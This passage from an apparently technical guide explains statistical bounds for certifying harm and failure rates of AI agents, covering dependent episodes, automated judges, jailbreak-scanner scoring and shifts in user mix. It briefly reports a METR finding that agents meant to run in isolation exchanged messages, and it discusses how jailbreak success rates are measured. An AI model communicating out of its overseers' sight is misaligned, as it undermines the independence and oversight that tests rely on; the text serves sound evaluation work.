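Suppose an agent's run has two stages that fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and both fail with probability q. The probability that at least one fails is R = p₁ + p₂ − q, where subtracting q corrects for the sum, which counts twice the runs in which both fail. Dropping q gives the union bound, R ≤ p₁ + p₂, which holds whether or not the stages are independent. If each stage fails 5 percent of the time, the bound is 10 percent, while R is 5 percent if the stages always fail together, 9.75 percent if they are independent, and 10 percent if they never fail together.

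In practice, the tester estimates these rates from an audit, a sample of independent runs with known correct labels. The audit gives upper confidence bounds U₁ and U₂ on the stage failure rates and a lower confidence bound L on the overlap q. The certificate is

R ≤ U₁ + U₂ − L.

If the upper bounds have a combined failure probability of δ₁ and the lower bound fails with probability δ₂, the certificate is wrong with probability at most δ₁ + δ₂. This step is also a union bound, so all three estimates can come from the same runs.

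With three or more stages, subtracting the overlap of every pair can remove too much. If three stages always fail together, with probability p, this gives 3p − 3p = 0, but the true failure rate is p. For K stages, Li subtracts only K − 1 overlaps, from pairs that connect all the stages without forming a loop. In the example, this gives 3p − 2p = p. This works because each stage adds at most its own failure rate minus its overlap with one earlier stage. The tester may choose the pairs after seeing the data, provided the lower bounds on the overlaps hold for all pairs at once. Li's experiments cover only two stages.

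### How many runs the correction needs

The exact lower bound on q is zero until the audit contains a run in which both stages fail. The tester needs about 3/q runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one. Li proves that no valid method can detect an overlap with far fewer runs.

The experiments used six open language models on two datasets, for a total of 12 configurations. Detecting the overlap required between 102 and 2,966 runs, depending on the configuration. The first audits had 397 runs for one dataset and 109 for the other, and in two configurations no run failed at both stages. Li then enlarged the audits to 3,500 and 1,376 runs. The average certificate was 0.106 without the overlap correction and 0.099 with it.

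Li got better results with a simpler method, counting the runs in which at least one stage failed and computing the exact pass-or-fail bound on that failure rate. This direct bound averaged 0.124 in the small audits and 0.086 in the large ones, where the average observed failure rate was 0.073. The method needs only one confidence bound, while the certificate combines the margins of three.

When an agent has two stages, a tester who can count joint failures can usually count failed runs too, so the certificate is rarely the best choice. It is more useful when an agent has many stages and the tester has either records only for pairs of stages or much more data on single stages than on whole runs.

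Li describes the direct bound of 0.086 as 13.7 percent tighter than the union bound of 0.10, but the two bounds come with different guarantees. The 0.10 is an average over the random examples used to set the cutoffs, so a particular agent can exceed it, and one configuration had an average failure rate of 0.106. The 0.086 is an audit bound that applies, with 95 percent confidence, to the agents Li tested.

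Showing that an agent meets a 10 percent limit takes many more runs than detecting an overlap, because the number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the distance between the true failure rate and the limit. If the true failure rate is 9 percent, it takes about 9,300 runs for the exact bound to have a 95 percent chance of falling below 10 percent. In the large audits, the direct bound was below 10 percent in only 7 of the 12 configurations.

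These failure rates mostly measure how often the agent gave no answer. Nearly every set of labels contained one label or none, and almost every failure was an empty set, which an operator can see and pass to a human analyst. Confident wrong labels would be more dangerous, but they were rare here.

The overlap can come from how a researcher designs the task. In an earlier version of the experiment, the second stage's label was the first stage's label renamed, and the average correlation between failures was 0.78. With a separate second task, the average fell to 0.30. The correlation was close to zero on one dataset. On the other, it was about 0.51 whether one model handled both stages or two different models did. This suggests that some records are hard for any model, and that using different models would therefore not make the stages independent.

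### Fifty episodes of a hundred steps

The direct audit treats each run as one observation, and the same choice works for step-by-step harm scores. Each episode is a cluster of steps, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to the episode averages, as it does for questions grouped by passage. *DAAF* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument for a system that diagnoses failures in agents. Its proof allows failure signals from the same observation to depend on each other, provided the observations are independent.

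Suppose a tester runs 50 independent episodes of 100 steps and gives each step a score between 0 and 1. At δ = 0.05, treating the 5,000 steps as independent gives a Hoeffding margin of 0.017. The correct margin, with n = 50, is

√(ln 20 / (2 × 50)) = 0.173.

The larger margin is necessary if mistakes persist across steps. Suppose the agent misunderstands the task in 5 percent of episodes and every step in those episodes is harmful, while all other episodes are harmless. The target mean is then 5 percent. A tester who applies the exact pass-or-fail bound to the 5,000 steps gets a bound below 5 percent whenever the sample contains two or fewer bad episodes, which happens in 54 percent of tests. If the sample contains no bad episodes, that bound is 0.06 percent, while Gaffke's bound on the 50 episode averages is 5.8 percent.

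As with repeated answers to one prompt, a bound on the average harm rate per step only weakly limits the share of episodes that contain any harm. An average rate of 1 percent per step allows every 100-step episode to contain one harmful step. If the tester instead scores each episode 1 when any step is harmful and 0 otherwise, 50 clean episodes give a bound of 5.8 percent on that share.

Reducing the Hoeffding margin to 0.05 takes 600 episodes, and comparing two ways of acting can take even more. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, studied how agents recover after a failure. From a saved state, they ran each recovery action many times and used Hoeffding bounds to identify the best one. When the best action's success rate was 0.40 higher than the next, 128 runs per action were enough to identify it 97.9 percent of the time. When the difference was 0.06,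 even 512 runs per action identified it less than 0.1 percent of the time. With three actions and δ = 0.05, their rule requires an observed lead of 0.137 after 512 runs. Starting every run from the same saved state keeps the runs comparable, but the result applies only to that state.

The number of episodes can serve as the sample size only if the episodes are independent. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, describes agents that were meant to run in isolation but had exchanged messages, which is evidence that separate runs may not be independent. Ordinary software can also connect runs, for example when one episode reads files left by the previous one. If 50 episodes run in five groups of ten, and episodes within a group can affect each other, only the five groups are independent, so the sample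 size is five and the Hoeffding margin is 0.55.

Reusing test data causes the same counting problem. Li repeated each experiment with five random splits of the same records. For the larger dataset, pooling the results would have counted 17,500 test runs from only 4,000 records. Li instead computed a separate bound for each split at δ = 0.01 and combined the five with a union bound. This still assumes the records are independent, which may be too optimistic if many came from the same attack.

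### What one long run can establish

Some agents run continuously, so the tester may have only one long episode. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality gives a bound for this case, but on a different quantity. Let mₜ be the expected score at step t, given everything that happened earlier in the run. Let m̄ be the average of these conditional means over all n steps. For scores between 0 and 1,

P(m̄ − X̄ ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²).

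The margin is the same as for independent scores. The earlier proof used independence to split the expected value of a product into separate factors. Here the proof removes one factor at a time, starting with the last step. Given the earlier steps, mₙ − Xₙ has mean zero and lies in an interval of length 1, so by Hoeffding's lemma the last factor's expected value is at most e^(λ²/8). The same argument then applies to each earlier step, back to the first.

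With 900 steps and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.041. The bound covers the average risk along the observed run, which can differ greatly from the average over all runs. Suppose that in one run out of ten, an agent misreads its instructions at the first step and is then harmful at every step. The average over all runs is 0.1. In the other nine runs, every score is zero and the bound is 0.041. The bound is correct for those runs, because their conditional means are zero after the first step, but it is less than half the average over all runs.

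The inequality is useful when the claim is about the run that took place. It also covers a tester who chooses each prompt after reading the previous answers. In that case, m̄ is the average expected harm on the prompts the tester chose. If the conditional mean is the same number μ at every step, whatever happened before, the inequality bounds μ.

### Markov chains

To bound a long-run average from one run, the tester has to assume that the influence of earlier steps fades. One way is to model the agent as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. If the chain starts from a stationary distribution, one that stays the same from step to step, the target mean is the average score under that distribution.

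The strength of the dependence is a number λ between 0 and 1. It is the largest possible correlation between a quantity computed from the current state and one computed from the next. Fan, Jiang and Sun (2018), in *Hoeffding's lemma for general Markov chains and its applications to statistical learning*, proved a version of Hoeffding's inequality that gives the upper bound

U = X̄ + √[ (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) · ln(1/δ)/(2n) ]

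for scores between 0 and 1. Kachaiev (2026), in *A short operator proof of Hoeffding inequalities for Markov chains*, gives a shorter proof of the same result. At λ = 0, the formula is the ordinary Hoeffding bound.

Suppose an agent is always in either a harmless state, with score 0, or a harmful one, with score 1, and keeps its state with probability 0.9 at each step. In the long run it spends half its time in each. Scores k steps apart have a correlation of 0.8^k, so λ = 0.8. Compared with independent scores, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of about

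1 + 2·(0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …) = 1 + 2 × 4 = 9.

The formula (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) gives the same factor. A run of 900 steps therefore gives about as much information as 100 independent scores, so the margin is 0.122 instead of 0.041. Fan and colleagues use a chain of this kind to show that no smaller factor is valid for every chain with the same λ.

The chain doesn't have to start from its stationary distribution. If no starting state is more than M times as likely as under that distribution, the failure probability grows by at most a factor of M. An agent that always starts in the harmless state of the example has M = 2. To offset this factor, the tester can compute the bound with δ = 0.025, which raises the margin from 0.122 to 0.136.

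The Markov assumption is hard to satisfy for an agent based on a language model, because the state has to include everything that affects the next step, such as the conversation so far, stored memories and files the agent has changed. If this record keeps growing, the agent never returns to an earlier state, and there may be no stationary distribution for the bound to describe.

### Leaving gaps between observations

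A less specific assumption is that events far apart in time are nearly independent. Let β(k) measure the dependence between the past and the future starting k steps later. It is the largest difference between any event's probability under their true joint distribution and its probability if the past and future were independent. A process is mixing in this sense if β(k) falls to zero as k grows.

The block method keeps B blocks of steps, each starting k steps after the previous one ends, and discards the steps between them. Treating the blocks as independent changes the probability of any event by at most (B − 1)·β(k). The tester subtracts this amount from δ and applies Hoeffding's inequality to the B block averages.

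In the two-state example, β(k) is 0.8^k/2. The simplest blocks are single steps, so suppose the tester keeps every thirtieth score from the 900. The correction is 29 × 0.8³⁰/2 = 0.018, which leaves 0.032 of the original δ = 0.05. The margin with 30 scores is

√(ln(1/0.032) / (2 × 30)) = 0.24.

This is twice the margin from the Markov-chain bound, but the method also works for processes that are not Markov chains. Longer blocks do not reduce the margin from Hoeffding's bound, because that bound allows for block averages of 0 or 1. If the process is stationary, longer blocks can reduce the margin from a bound that uses the observed spread, such as Gaffke's.

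### Why one run cannot confirm its own mixing rate

Both methods need a number that the tester usually doesn't know, either λ or β(k). Kachaiev notes that an upper limit on λ is enough, but a single run may not show how large that limit has to be.

Suppose the agent in the two-state example switches states with probability 1 in 10,000 at each step, instead of 1 in 10. It still spends half its time in the harmful state over the long run, so the target mean is 0.5. But about 46 percent of 900-step runs start in the harmless state and never leave it. Every score in these runs is zero, as it would be for an agent that is always harmless. The true λ is 0.9998, so the variance factor is about 10,000 and the effective sample size of a 900-step run is less than one independent score.

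Estimating the correlation from the scores doesn't solve this problem. If the agent stayed in the harmless state for a whole run, and that state occasionally produced minor flaws at random, successive scores would look almost independent, but the estimate would describe only that state. Several runs from different starting points can reveal slow switching if their averages disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence that the agent doesn't switch, because all the runs may have missed the same rare state.

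A more reliable approach is to make the episodes independent by fully resetting the agent after every 30 steps, which divides 900 steps into 30 episodes. The reset has to clear memory, files and any other state that could carry over. With 30 independent episodes, the Hoeffding margin is 0.223, slightly smaller than with the block method, and the tester doesn't need to know a mixing rate. However, the bound covers only the first 30 steps after a reset, so it excludes harm that develops later in a long run.

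## Scores assigned by an automated judge

Few testers can have people score thousands of outputs. Most use an automated judge, such as a list of keywords, a trained classifier like HC-RLHF's cost model, or a language model with grading instructions. A bound computed from the judge's scores applies only to the judge's average score, so more data cannot correct the judge's systematic errors.

### A judge that misses one harmful output in five

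Suppose 5 percent of a system's outputs are harmful. The judge misses 20 percent of them and never flags a harmless output, so it flags 4 percent of all outputs. As the sample grows, the exact pass-or-fail bound approaches 4 percent. The table shows how often a 95 percent bound is at or above the true rate of 5 percent.

| Outputs judged | 100 | 400 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
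| Coverage of the true harm rate | 91% | 81% | 59% | 8% | under 0.1% |

The margin is usually large enough to make up for the judge's error with 100 outputs, but almost never with 10,000. Hoeffding's margin is larger, so the same failure occurs at larger sample sizes. At about 15,000 outputs, that margin has shrunk to 0.01, so the bound is too low about half the time, and at 60,000 outputs the bound is nearly always too low.

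Every error here lowers the score, so averaging doesn't cancel the errors as it would if they were equally likely to raise it. The average stays a fifth too low whether the judge misses outputs at random or always misses the same kind.

### Fifty thousand judgments of 141 responses

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured how much scores depend on the judge and its settings. The safety experiment used 36 prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark of hazardous requests, and 141 responses from four AI systems. Three language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) judged whether each response was safe. Each model judged every response eight times for each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures, for a total of 50,760 judgments costing about $12.

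Messing then fitted a model that divides the variance of the scores among these sources. The largest share, 43.9 percent, came from judges disagreeing about particular responses. Random variation between repeated judgments accounted for 28 percent and differences between the responses for 18 percent. The wording of the instructions and the temperature each contributed less than 5 percent. Most responses got the same label from every judge, and the disagreement came from a small group of borderline cases.

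More capable judges did not agree with each other more. On 24 of the responses, disagreement about particular responses made up 23.8 percent of the variance for the original judges but 60.6 percent for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. These shares are imprecise with so few responses, but they do not support the idea that better models will settle the borderline cases.

The usual 95 percent interval doesn't account for variation from the choice of judge, wording and temperature. Messing computed the interval separately for each of the 45 combinations of these and checked whether it contained the average over all 45. It did so 80 percent of the time for safety and 49 percent of the time for ratings of political responses on a five-point scale. Intervals that included the missing sources of variance contained the average 93 percent of the time in both cases. Each interval used the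 same responses as the overall average, so the misses came entirely from the choice of judge and settings. A new sample of responses would have added further error.

In Messing's simulation, coverage of the usual interval got worse with more data, falling from 45 percent with 20 items to 5 percent with 2,000. The choice of judge, wording and temperature typically shifts the average by about 0.23 points, while the interval extends about 0.15 points either side of the estimate with 20 items and only 0.015 with 2,000. Because Messing made the three sources about equally large to keep the effect of each visible, the 5 percent figure illustrates the mechanism and doesn't predict coverage in a real test.

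Disagreement about particular responses is the largest component in the safety data, but it does not cause this decline. It partly cancels out over many responses, and Messing's formula divides it by the number of responses times the number of judges. Scoring more responses does not reduce a judge's overall leniency or the effect of a particular wording on that judge's average.

### Replacing the judge on fixed outputs

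*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice of judge affects the scores from Garak, an open-source program that attacks a language model and reports the share of attacks that succeed. Most of Garak's built-in judges look for fixed words or patterns. The researchers ran 25 categories of attack on three models, then had Grok 4.1 judge the same responses under a general definition of success.

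The two judges disagreed on more than 5 percent of responses in 22 categories and on more than half in six. Disagreement ranged from 1.3 percent in one category to 97 percent in another, where Garak's prompts are meant to get the model to support false claims.

These figures are upper limits on how much the attack success rate can change, and the actual change may be much smaller. Two judges report the same rate if each flags ten responses that the other clears. The study's headline figure, that success rates can vary by up to ±33 percent, is also an upper limit. Erez and colleagues calculated it from how often Grok disagreed with a third model, GPT-5.2, used as the reference.

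The reference model, GPT-5.2, disagreed with a human annotator, the paper's first author, on 14 of 200 responses, or 7 percent. Ten of these errors were false alarms and four were misses. They partly cancelled, so the success rate moved by only 3 percentage points.

Garak's built-in judges agreed with GPT-5.2 in 72 percent of cases, and Grok agreed with it in 89 percent. But the built-in judges did better in four of the 22 categories, so replacing all of them with a language model would make some results worse.

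### When attack success rates are comparable

Two judges may disagree because one makes more mistakes or because they define success differently. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) separate these problems in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They argue that attack success rates support a comparison if the underlying quantities are comparable and each rate validly measures its quantity.

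One published comparison did not meet the first condition. It gave a success rate of 89 percent for a new attack on Llama 2 and 31 percent for an older one, but the new attack had 392 attempts at each harmful request and the older one had a single attempt. A request that succeeds 1 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the two rates are weak evidence of which attack is better. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated a set of harmful requests 50 times at a high temperature, without any attack, 83 percent succeeded at least once on a smaller Llama 2 model. The best attack in an earlier study of that model had a success rate of 88 percent, though that study used a different judge.

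A rate can also be invalid because the test prompts are not harmful. One dataset listed ten requests as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activity. The researchers found that one was a clear violation, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. The test counts answers to those two as successful attacks, even though answering them does not make a system unsafe.

Judge errors can make equally safe systems look different. Let μ be the true success rate, T the share of successful attacks that the judge detects, and F the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected reported rate is

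q = T·μ + F·(1 − μ).

Suppose μ is 50 percent for two systems and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on both. A system with T = 0.76 and F = 0.16 would have a reported rate of 46 percent, while one with T = 0.90 and F = 0.30 would have a reported rate of 60 percent. Using the same judge for both systems, or checking only its overall accuracy, would not reveal the problem. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which two judges often mistook safe responses from Claude 2.1 for harmful ones, an error they rarely made with other models.

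### Several judges

Using several judges and treating them as a sample is one way to include the choice of judge in the margin. For the 141 safety responses, Messing estimates that using three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49 percent but require nine times as many judgments as one judge with one wording. The full set of 50,760 judgments would reduce it by only another 3 percent.

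However, three judges are a very small sample. Suppose they flag 2, 4 and 6 percent of a large set of outputs. The average is 4 percent, with a standard error of 1.15 points. The t multiplier for three observations is 2.92, which gives an upper bound of 7.4 percent. This bound assumes the judges were drawn at random from some population, but testers choose them from a few well-known models with similar training.

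The bound also covers the average verdict of such judges, which may differ from the true harm rate. If every judge misses 20 percent of harmful outputs, their average score is still 20 percent too low. A majority vote among three judges would miss 10.4 percent of harmful outputs if their misses were independent, but the full 20 percent if they all missed the same ones.

The average over judges is sometimes not a useful target. When Messing had the three judges compare pairs of political responses, one chose the first response 5 to 15 percent of the time, another 22 to 34 percent and the third 55 to 71 percent, depending on the settings. Messing left this experiment out of the coverage results because the overall average of 34 percent didn't represent any judge's verdict.

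### Correcting for known error rates

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can solve the earlier formula for the true rate:

μ = (q − F) / (T − F).

In the opening example, q is 0.04, T is 0.8 and F is zero, so μ is 0.04/0.8 = 0.05. The correction also divides the margin by T − F, which makes it 25 percent larger here. If the judge is barely better than chance, T − F is close to zero and the margin becomes very large.

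In practice, the tester must estimate T and F from outputs that people have labeled, and the bound must allow for error in those estimates. An upper bound on harm requires estimating T but not F, because false alarms can only raise q, so μ is at most q/T. If U is an upper bound on q and L is a lower bound on T, each with failure probability δ/2, then U/L is an upper bound on μ with failure probability at most δ.

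Suppose the true harm rate is 5 percent and the judge flags 800 of 20,000 outputs. The exact 95 percent upper bound on q, the rate at which the judge flags outputs, is 4.2 percent, which is below the true harm rate. If the tester knows that T, the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags, is 0.8, the corrected bound is 5.3 percent. If the tester instead estimates T from 50 outputs that people have confirmed as harmful, and the judge flagged 40 of them, the bound rises to 6.5 percent. If the judge flagged 400 of 500 confirmed outputs, the bound is 5.6 percent.

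Ignoring false alarms is safe, but it can greatly overstate the rate of harm when harm is rare. If 1 percent of outputs are harmful, T is 0.8 and F is 0.02, the judge flags 2.8 percent of outputs, and most of those flags are wrong. Dividing by T gives 3.5 percent, more than three times the true rate. Subtracting F removes the excess, but then a small error in F can change the estimate a lot.

The labeled outputs must also resemble those in the test. A detection rate measured on another system's outputs may be wrong for the system being tested, as the case of Claude 2.1 shows. Drawing the labeled outputs at random from the test solves this problem, but at a harm rate of 5 percent, people have to read about 1,000 outputs to find 50 harmful ones.

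### Adding human labels

Those 1,000 human labels would give a bound of 6.3 percent on their own, slightly better than the corrected bound of 6.5 percent. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes better use of both sources. It takes the judge's average over many outputs and adds the average difference between human and judge scores on the labeled ones:

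estimate = average of J over N outputs + average of (Y − J) over n labeled outputs.

J is the judge's score and Y the human score. The first average tends to q and the second to μ − q, so their sum tends to μ however bad the judge is. The tester doesn't need to know T or F, but people must correctly label a random sample from the same population.

A good judge makes the estimate more precise. If the labeled outputs are separate from the N judged ones, the variance is

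Var(J)/N + Var(Y − J)/n.

In the example, Y − J is 1 for the 1 percent of outputs that are harmful but that the judge misses, and 0 for the rest. With N = 20,000 and n = 1,000, the standard error is 0.0034, half that of the human labels alone, so the estimate is as precise as one from about 4,000 human labels. If the judge also raised false alarms on 5 percent of outputs, the variance of Y − J would be larger than that of Y, and the tester would do better to ignore the judge or give its scores less weight.

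The table compares the methods when the judge flags 800 of 20,000 outputs. People review another 1,000 outputs and find 50 harmful ones, 10 of which the judge missed.

| Method | 95 percent upper bound on the harm rate |
|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 4.2% |
| Judge corrected with T estimated from the 50 harmful outputs | 6.5% |
| 1,000 human labels alone | 6.3% |
| Prediction-powered, normal approximation | 5.6% |
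| Judge's rate plus missed share, with an exact bound on each | 6.1% |

The normal approximation is risky here because the correction depends on a few misses. With only 200 labeled outputs, there is a 13 percent chance that none is a miss, in which case the correction would be zero and the bound would again approach 4 percent. The exact bound on the missed share, used in the last row of the table, avoids this problem but loses most of the gain over human labels alone.

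Disagreement between judges can show where human labels are most useful. In another of Messing's experiments, nine people rated 50 responses about political institutions. The automated verdicts always matched the human majority on the third of responses where they varied least, but matched it only 54.6 percent of the time on the third where they varied most. A tester could send more of the disputed responses to people, but would then have to weight each label by the inverse of its chance of selection. Labeling only disputed responses would miss errors that all the judges share.

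### A guarantee for the judge

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) gives an upper bound on a judge's average error. The error can be the share of wrong verdicts or the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the judge's stated probability and the correct label. The bound holds with 95 percent probability over the labeled sample, and the same sample can also train the judge.

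PAC-Bayes bounds allow for overfitting by covering every judge that training could produce. A simplified version gives each judge a share of δ that halves with every bit needed to describe its changes from the original model. For a judge with a description of b bits, the Hoeffding margin is then

√((b·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

With 80 bits and 792 labeled examples, this is 0.19. With a million bits, it exceeds 1 even with 300,000 examples. Lamb and colleagues use a tighter formula, which also gives smaller values for shorter descriptions.

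They therefore adapted existing safety classifiers by adjusting very few numbers and storing each one at low precision. For one model with 8 billion parameters, the changes took as few as 80 bits, plus a small overhead. On a dataset of about 300,000 examples, these judges had certified error rates between 16.9 and 22.6 percent. Judges trained with LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, had error rates 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points lower on test data, but took so many bits to describe that the bound on their error rate was 100 percent.

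The method is most useful when labels are scarce. With 300,000 labeled examples, a developer could set aside 5,000 and get a Hoeffding margin of 0.017 for any judge, including one trained with standard LoRA.

A judge can have a low error rate and still detect no harm. If 5 percent of outputs are harmful, a judge that calls everything harmless is wrong only 5 percent of the time. The certificate still limits the harm rate, because μ can exceed q by at most the judge's error rate. But if the judge flags 4 percent of outputs and its certified error rate is 16.9 percent, that limit is 20.9 percent before adding a margin for q.

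The guarantee assumes that the human labels are correct and that the labeled examples are independent draws from the population the judge will face. Lamb and colleagues exclude from it changes to the system being judged, its system prompt, its decoding settings or the mix of user prompts. A developer who updates the system therefore needs new labels and a new certificate, even if the judge stays the same.

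## A change in the mix of users within stated limits

Even a judge that makes no mistakes scores only the requests in the test, and users may send a different mix. Suppose a system gives harmful outputs to 1 percent of ordinary requests and 15 percent of difficult ones. The test prompts are 90 percent ordinary and 10 percent difficult, so the average harm on the test distribution is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 2.4%.

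After release, 30 percent of requests are difficult. The system responds to each kind of request exactly as before, but the target mean is now

0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 5.2%.

With 10,000 test prompts and δ = 0.05, the Hoeffding margin is 1.2 percentage points, so a typical bound is 3.6 percent. This system would pass a safety test with a threshold of 4 percent and be released. As with a judge's systematic errors, more data doesn't help. With a million prompts from the old mix, the typical bound is about 2.5 percent, but it still applies only to the old mix.

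### Corrections for scores between 0 and 1

A tester who can put an upper limit on how much the test and deployment distributions differ can correct the bound without knowing which requests will become more common. Let x be an output together with its prompt, and let P(x) and Q(x) be its probabilities under the test and deployment distributions. Its harm score is c(x), and the average scores under P and Q are μ_P and μ_Q.

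One correction uses the total variation distance d, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. The change in average harm is

μ_Q − μ_P = Σ c(x)·[Q(x) − P(x)].

Outputs that become less common contribute zero or less, so leaving them out cannot lower the sum. For the rest, c(x) is at most 1, so the sum is at most the total increase in their probability. That increase is d, because no other event gains more probability. Hence

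μ_Q ≤ μ_P + d.

The other correction uses the largest importance weight W, the highest value of Q(x)/P(x). Since harm scores are never negative,

μ_Q = Σ c(x)·[Q(x)/P(x)]·P(x) ≤ W·Σ c(x)·P(x) = W·μ_P.

In the example, only the shares of the two kinds of request change. The share of difficult requests rises by 0.2, so d = 0.2 and the first correction gives 2.4 + 20 = 22.4 percent. Difficult requests become three times as common, so W = 3 and the second correction gives 3 × 2.4 = 7.2 percent.

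These figures do not include sampling error. If U is a valid upper bound on μ_P, then U + d and W·U are valid upper bounds on μ_Q with the same δ. The typical Hoeffding bound of 3.6 percent becomes 23.6 percent with the first correction and 10.9 percent with the second. Both corrections use the same U, so a tester who trusts both limits can report the smaller bound without dividing δ between them.

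Adding d allows for the possibility that all the extra requests produce the worst harm, however safe the system looked in the test. Multiplying by W makes the correction proportional to the observed harm, which helps when harm is rare. But W is infinite if deployment contains any kind of request that the test could not have included, even if d is small.

Giguere (2021), in *Safe and Practical Machine Learning*, a dissertation on safety guarantees for machine learning, uses a third measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the deployment distribution from the test distribution. For pass-or-fail scores, the correction gives the highest harm rate ν that satisfies

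ν·ln(ν/μ_P) + (1 − ν)·ln((1 − ν)/(1 − μ_P)) ≤ ε,

where ε is the assumed limit on the divergence. In the example the divergence is 0.154, which gives 14.8 percent, between the other two results.

### Reweighting by known group shares

All three corrections give figures well above the true 5.2 percent because they ignore which requests become more common and how harmful the outputs for those requests are. A tester who knows the new share of each group can get closer. *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) studies this case for models that make decisions about people. The paper calls this demographic shift because the groups are usually categories such as race or sex.

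The method assumes that only the group shares change. Within each group, the distribution of cases must be the same before and after release. In the example, difficult requests may become more common, but the average difficult request must not become more dangerous.

Let p_t be the share of group t in the test and q_t its share in deployment. Each score from group t gets the weight q_t/p_t. This weighting works for the same reason as the importance weights used earlier to judge a new policy. Here the weights are 0.7/0.9 = 0.78 for ordinary requests and 0.3/0.1 = 3 for difficult ones, and the weighted scores average 5.2 percent.

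Both usual bounds then apply to the weighted scores. For harm scores between 0 and 1, Giguere's Hoeffding version multiplies the usual margin by the largest weight, which is 3 here, because a weighted score can be that high. With 10,000 prompts, the margin grows from 1.2 to 3.7 percentage points, and the typical bound is 8.9 percent. The t version uses the standard deviation of the weighted scores and typically gives a bound of 5.8 percent. The weighted scores have a skewness of about 7.6, so by the earlier approximation the t bound fails about 5.8 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

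For a plain average like this one, the tester can get a tighter valid bound by averaging the scores within each group before combining them. Given the number of prompts n_t from each group, the estimate is Σ q_t·X̄_t, where X̄_t is the group's average score, and Hoeffding's margin is

√(ln(1/δ)·Σ(q_t²/n_t) / 2).

This is the formula used earlier for clusters of unequal size, applied to individual scores. With 9,000 ordinary and 1,000 difficult prompts, the margin is 1.5 points and the typical bound is 6.7 percent. The weighted version is looser because it allows every score to vary as much as a score from the most heavily weighted group. A tester who knows the new mix beforehand can use 7,000 ordinary and 3,000 difficult prompts, which brings the margin back to 1.2 points.

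Averaging by group also removes the need to know p_t. Giguere's bounds assume the test-time shares are known, but in practice a tester often has to estimate them from the data. The dissertation lists this assumption as a limitation.

Some claims cover only part of the population, such as a claim about the average harm on requests from minors. Each group's weight is then its new share of those requests divided by its old share. Giguere uses Bayes' rule to calculate the new share from the overall group shares in deployment and the proportion of each group's requests that come from minors. That proportion stays fixed under the assumption that nothing changes within a group.

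### Shares known only within a range

Developers rarely know the future mix exactly, but they may be able to give lower and upper limits for each group's share. Giguere computes the bound for every mix within those limits and reports the highest. The true mix is one of them, so the reported value is at least as high as the bound for the true mix. The tester therefore doesn't have to divide δ among the possible mixes.

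If the share of difficult requests could be anywhere from 10 to 40 percent, the worst mix in the example has 40 percent difficult requests. The average harm is then 6.6 percent and the largest weight is 4. With 10,000 prompts, the upper bound is typically 11.5 percent using the weighted Hoeffding method, 7.4 percent using the t method, and 8.3 percent using Hoeffding on the group averages.

With more groups and known harm rates, the tester could find the worst mix by starting every group at its lowest share, then giving the remainder to the groups with the highest harm rates first. For example, suppose three groups have the following harm rates and limits.

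| Harm rate | Lowest share | Highest share | Share in the worst mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| 5% | 10% | 30% | 25% |
| 15% | 5% | 25% | 25% |

The lowest shares add up to 65 percent. Of the remaining 35 percentage points, 20 go to the most harmful group, which brings it to its limit, and 15 go to the middle group. The average harm of this mix is 5.5 percent.

In a real test the harm rates are estimates, and the margin also depends on the mix. A group with few test prompts may look fairly safe but have a large margin, so the search has to maximize the estimate plus the margin. The largest weight can switch from one group to another as the mix changes, which gives the Hoeffding bound sharp corners. Giguere therefore uses a numerical method called simplicial homology optimization. If the search stops before reaching the worst mix, the reported bound may be too low.

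For the average harm score, a tester with only a few groups can avoid that risk by having a computer calculate the bound at every corner of the allowed region. The bound is highest at one of these corners, because the estimated average is linear in the shares and the margins above are convex in them. At a corner, every group except at most one is at its lowest or highest share. Five groups have at most 80 corners.

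### Student records with a changing racial mix

Giguere tested the method on records of 43,303 university applicants. The models used nine entrance-exam scores to predict whether a student's grade point average would exceed 3.0. A model counted as unsafe if it treated men and women too differently by one of five definitions of fairness. Under one definition, demographic parity, the shares of men and women predicted to exceed 3.0 could differ by at most 10 percentage points. The racial mix of students could change after training.

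The allowed range for each racial group ran from 0.7·p_t to 0.7·p_t + 0.3, which is equivalent to letting any mix of groups replace 30 percent of the students. The range is very wide for a small group. A group that made up 2 percent of the original population could have any share from 1.4 to 31.4 percent, and its records could need a weight of almost 16.

In each trial, Giguere drew a training set from the records, trained models with and without the correction, and then searched the allowed range for the racial mix under which each model was least fair. Treating the full set of records as the population made it possible to calculate each model's true fairness exactly. There were 25 trials at each training-set size, with δ = 0.05.

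| Method | Unsafe on the original mix | Unsafe on the worst allowed mix | Returned a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding or t, uncorrected | Never | More than 5% of the time | With less data than the corrected versions |
| t, corrected | Within the 5% limit | Within the 5% limit | Consistently, with enough data |
| Hoeffding, corrected | No model to judge | No model to judge | Never |

The uncorrected methods stayed within their stated failure rate for the original mix of users but exceeded it when the mix changed. Their failure rates after the change are for the worst mix in the range, so a typical change of the same size would cause fewer failures.

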